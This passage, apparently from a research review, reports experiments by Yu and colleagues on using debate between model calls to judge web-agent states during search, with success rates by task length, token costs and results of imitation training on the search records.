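The average gain on the first three sets (910 tasks in total) was 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The debate version used between 1% and 47% more tokens, depending on the tasks. Debate seemed to help most with long tasks. On those that would take a person ten steps or more, success rose from 19.9% to 23.6%, while on those of one to three steps it fell from 50.7% to 49.3%. Yu and colleagues think that arguing against a state makes the model more critical, which prevents errors in long tasks but in easy ones leads it to avoid problems that don't exist.

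The small gain is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found about labelling, because all three calls used the same model and the critic had no obvious advantage over the judge. A stronger critic might have helped more. The debates were about the page that an action led to, not the proposed action itself, so the agent had to be able to try an action and then go back. A coding agent could do this in an isolated copy of the login service, but not with a merge into the live one.

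Yu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 35 records of these searches, which included the actions and the debates' estimates. The model learned to explore and turn back without a separate search program. It succeeded on 80% of the tasks in its training data and 18.6% of the others. All the records came from searches with debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on records from searches with a single judge would have worked less well.

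The training also consisted of imitating the records, so a verdict never served as the reward for a step. Sukovic and Radanovic did use debate verdicts as step rewards for their sepsis agent, but Farquhar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues did not do so in their experiments on language-model agents.
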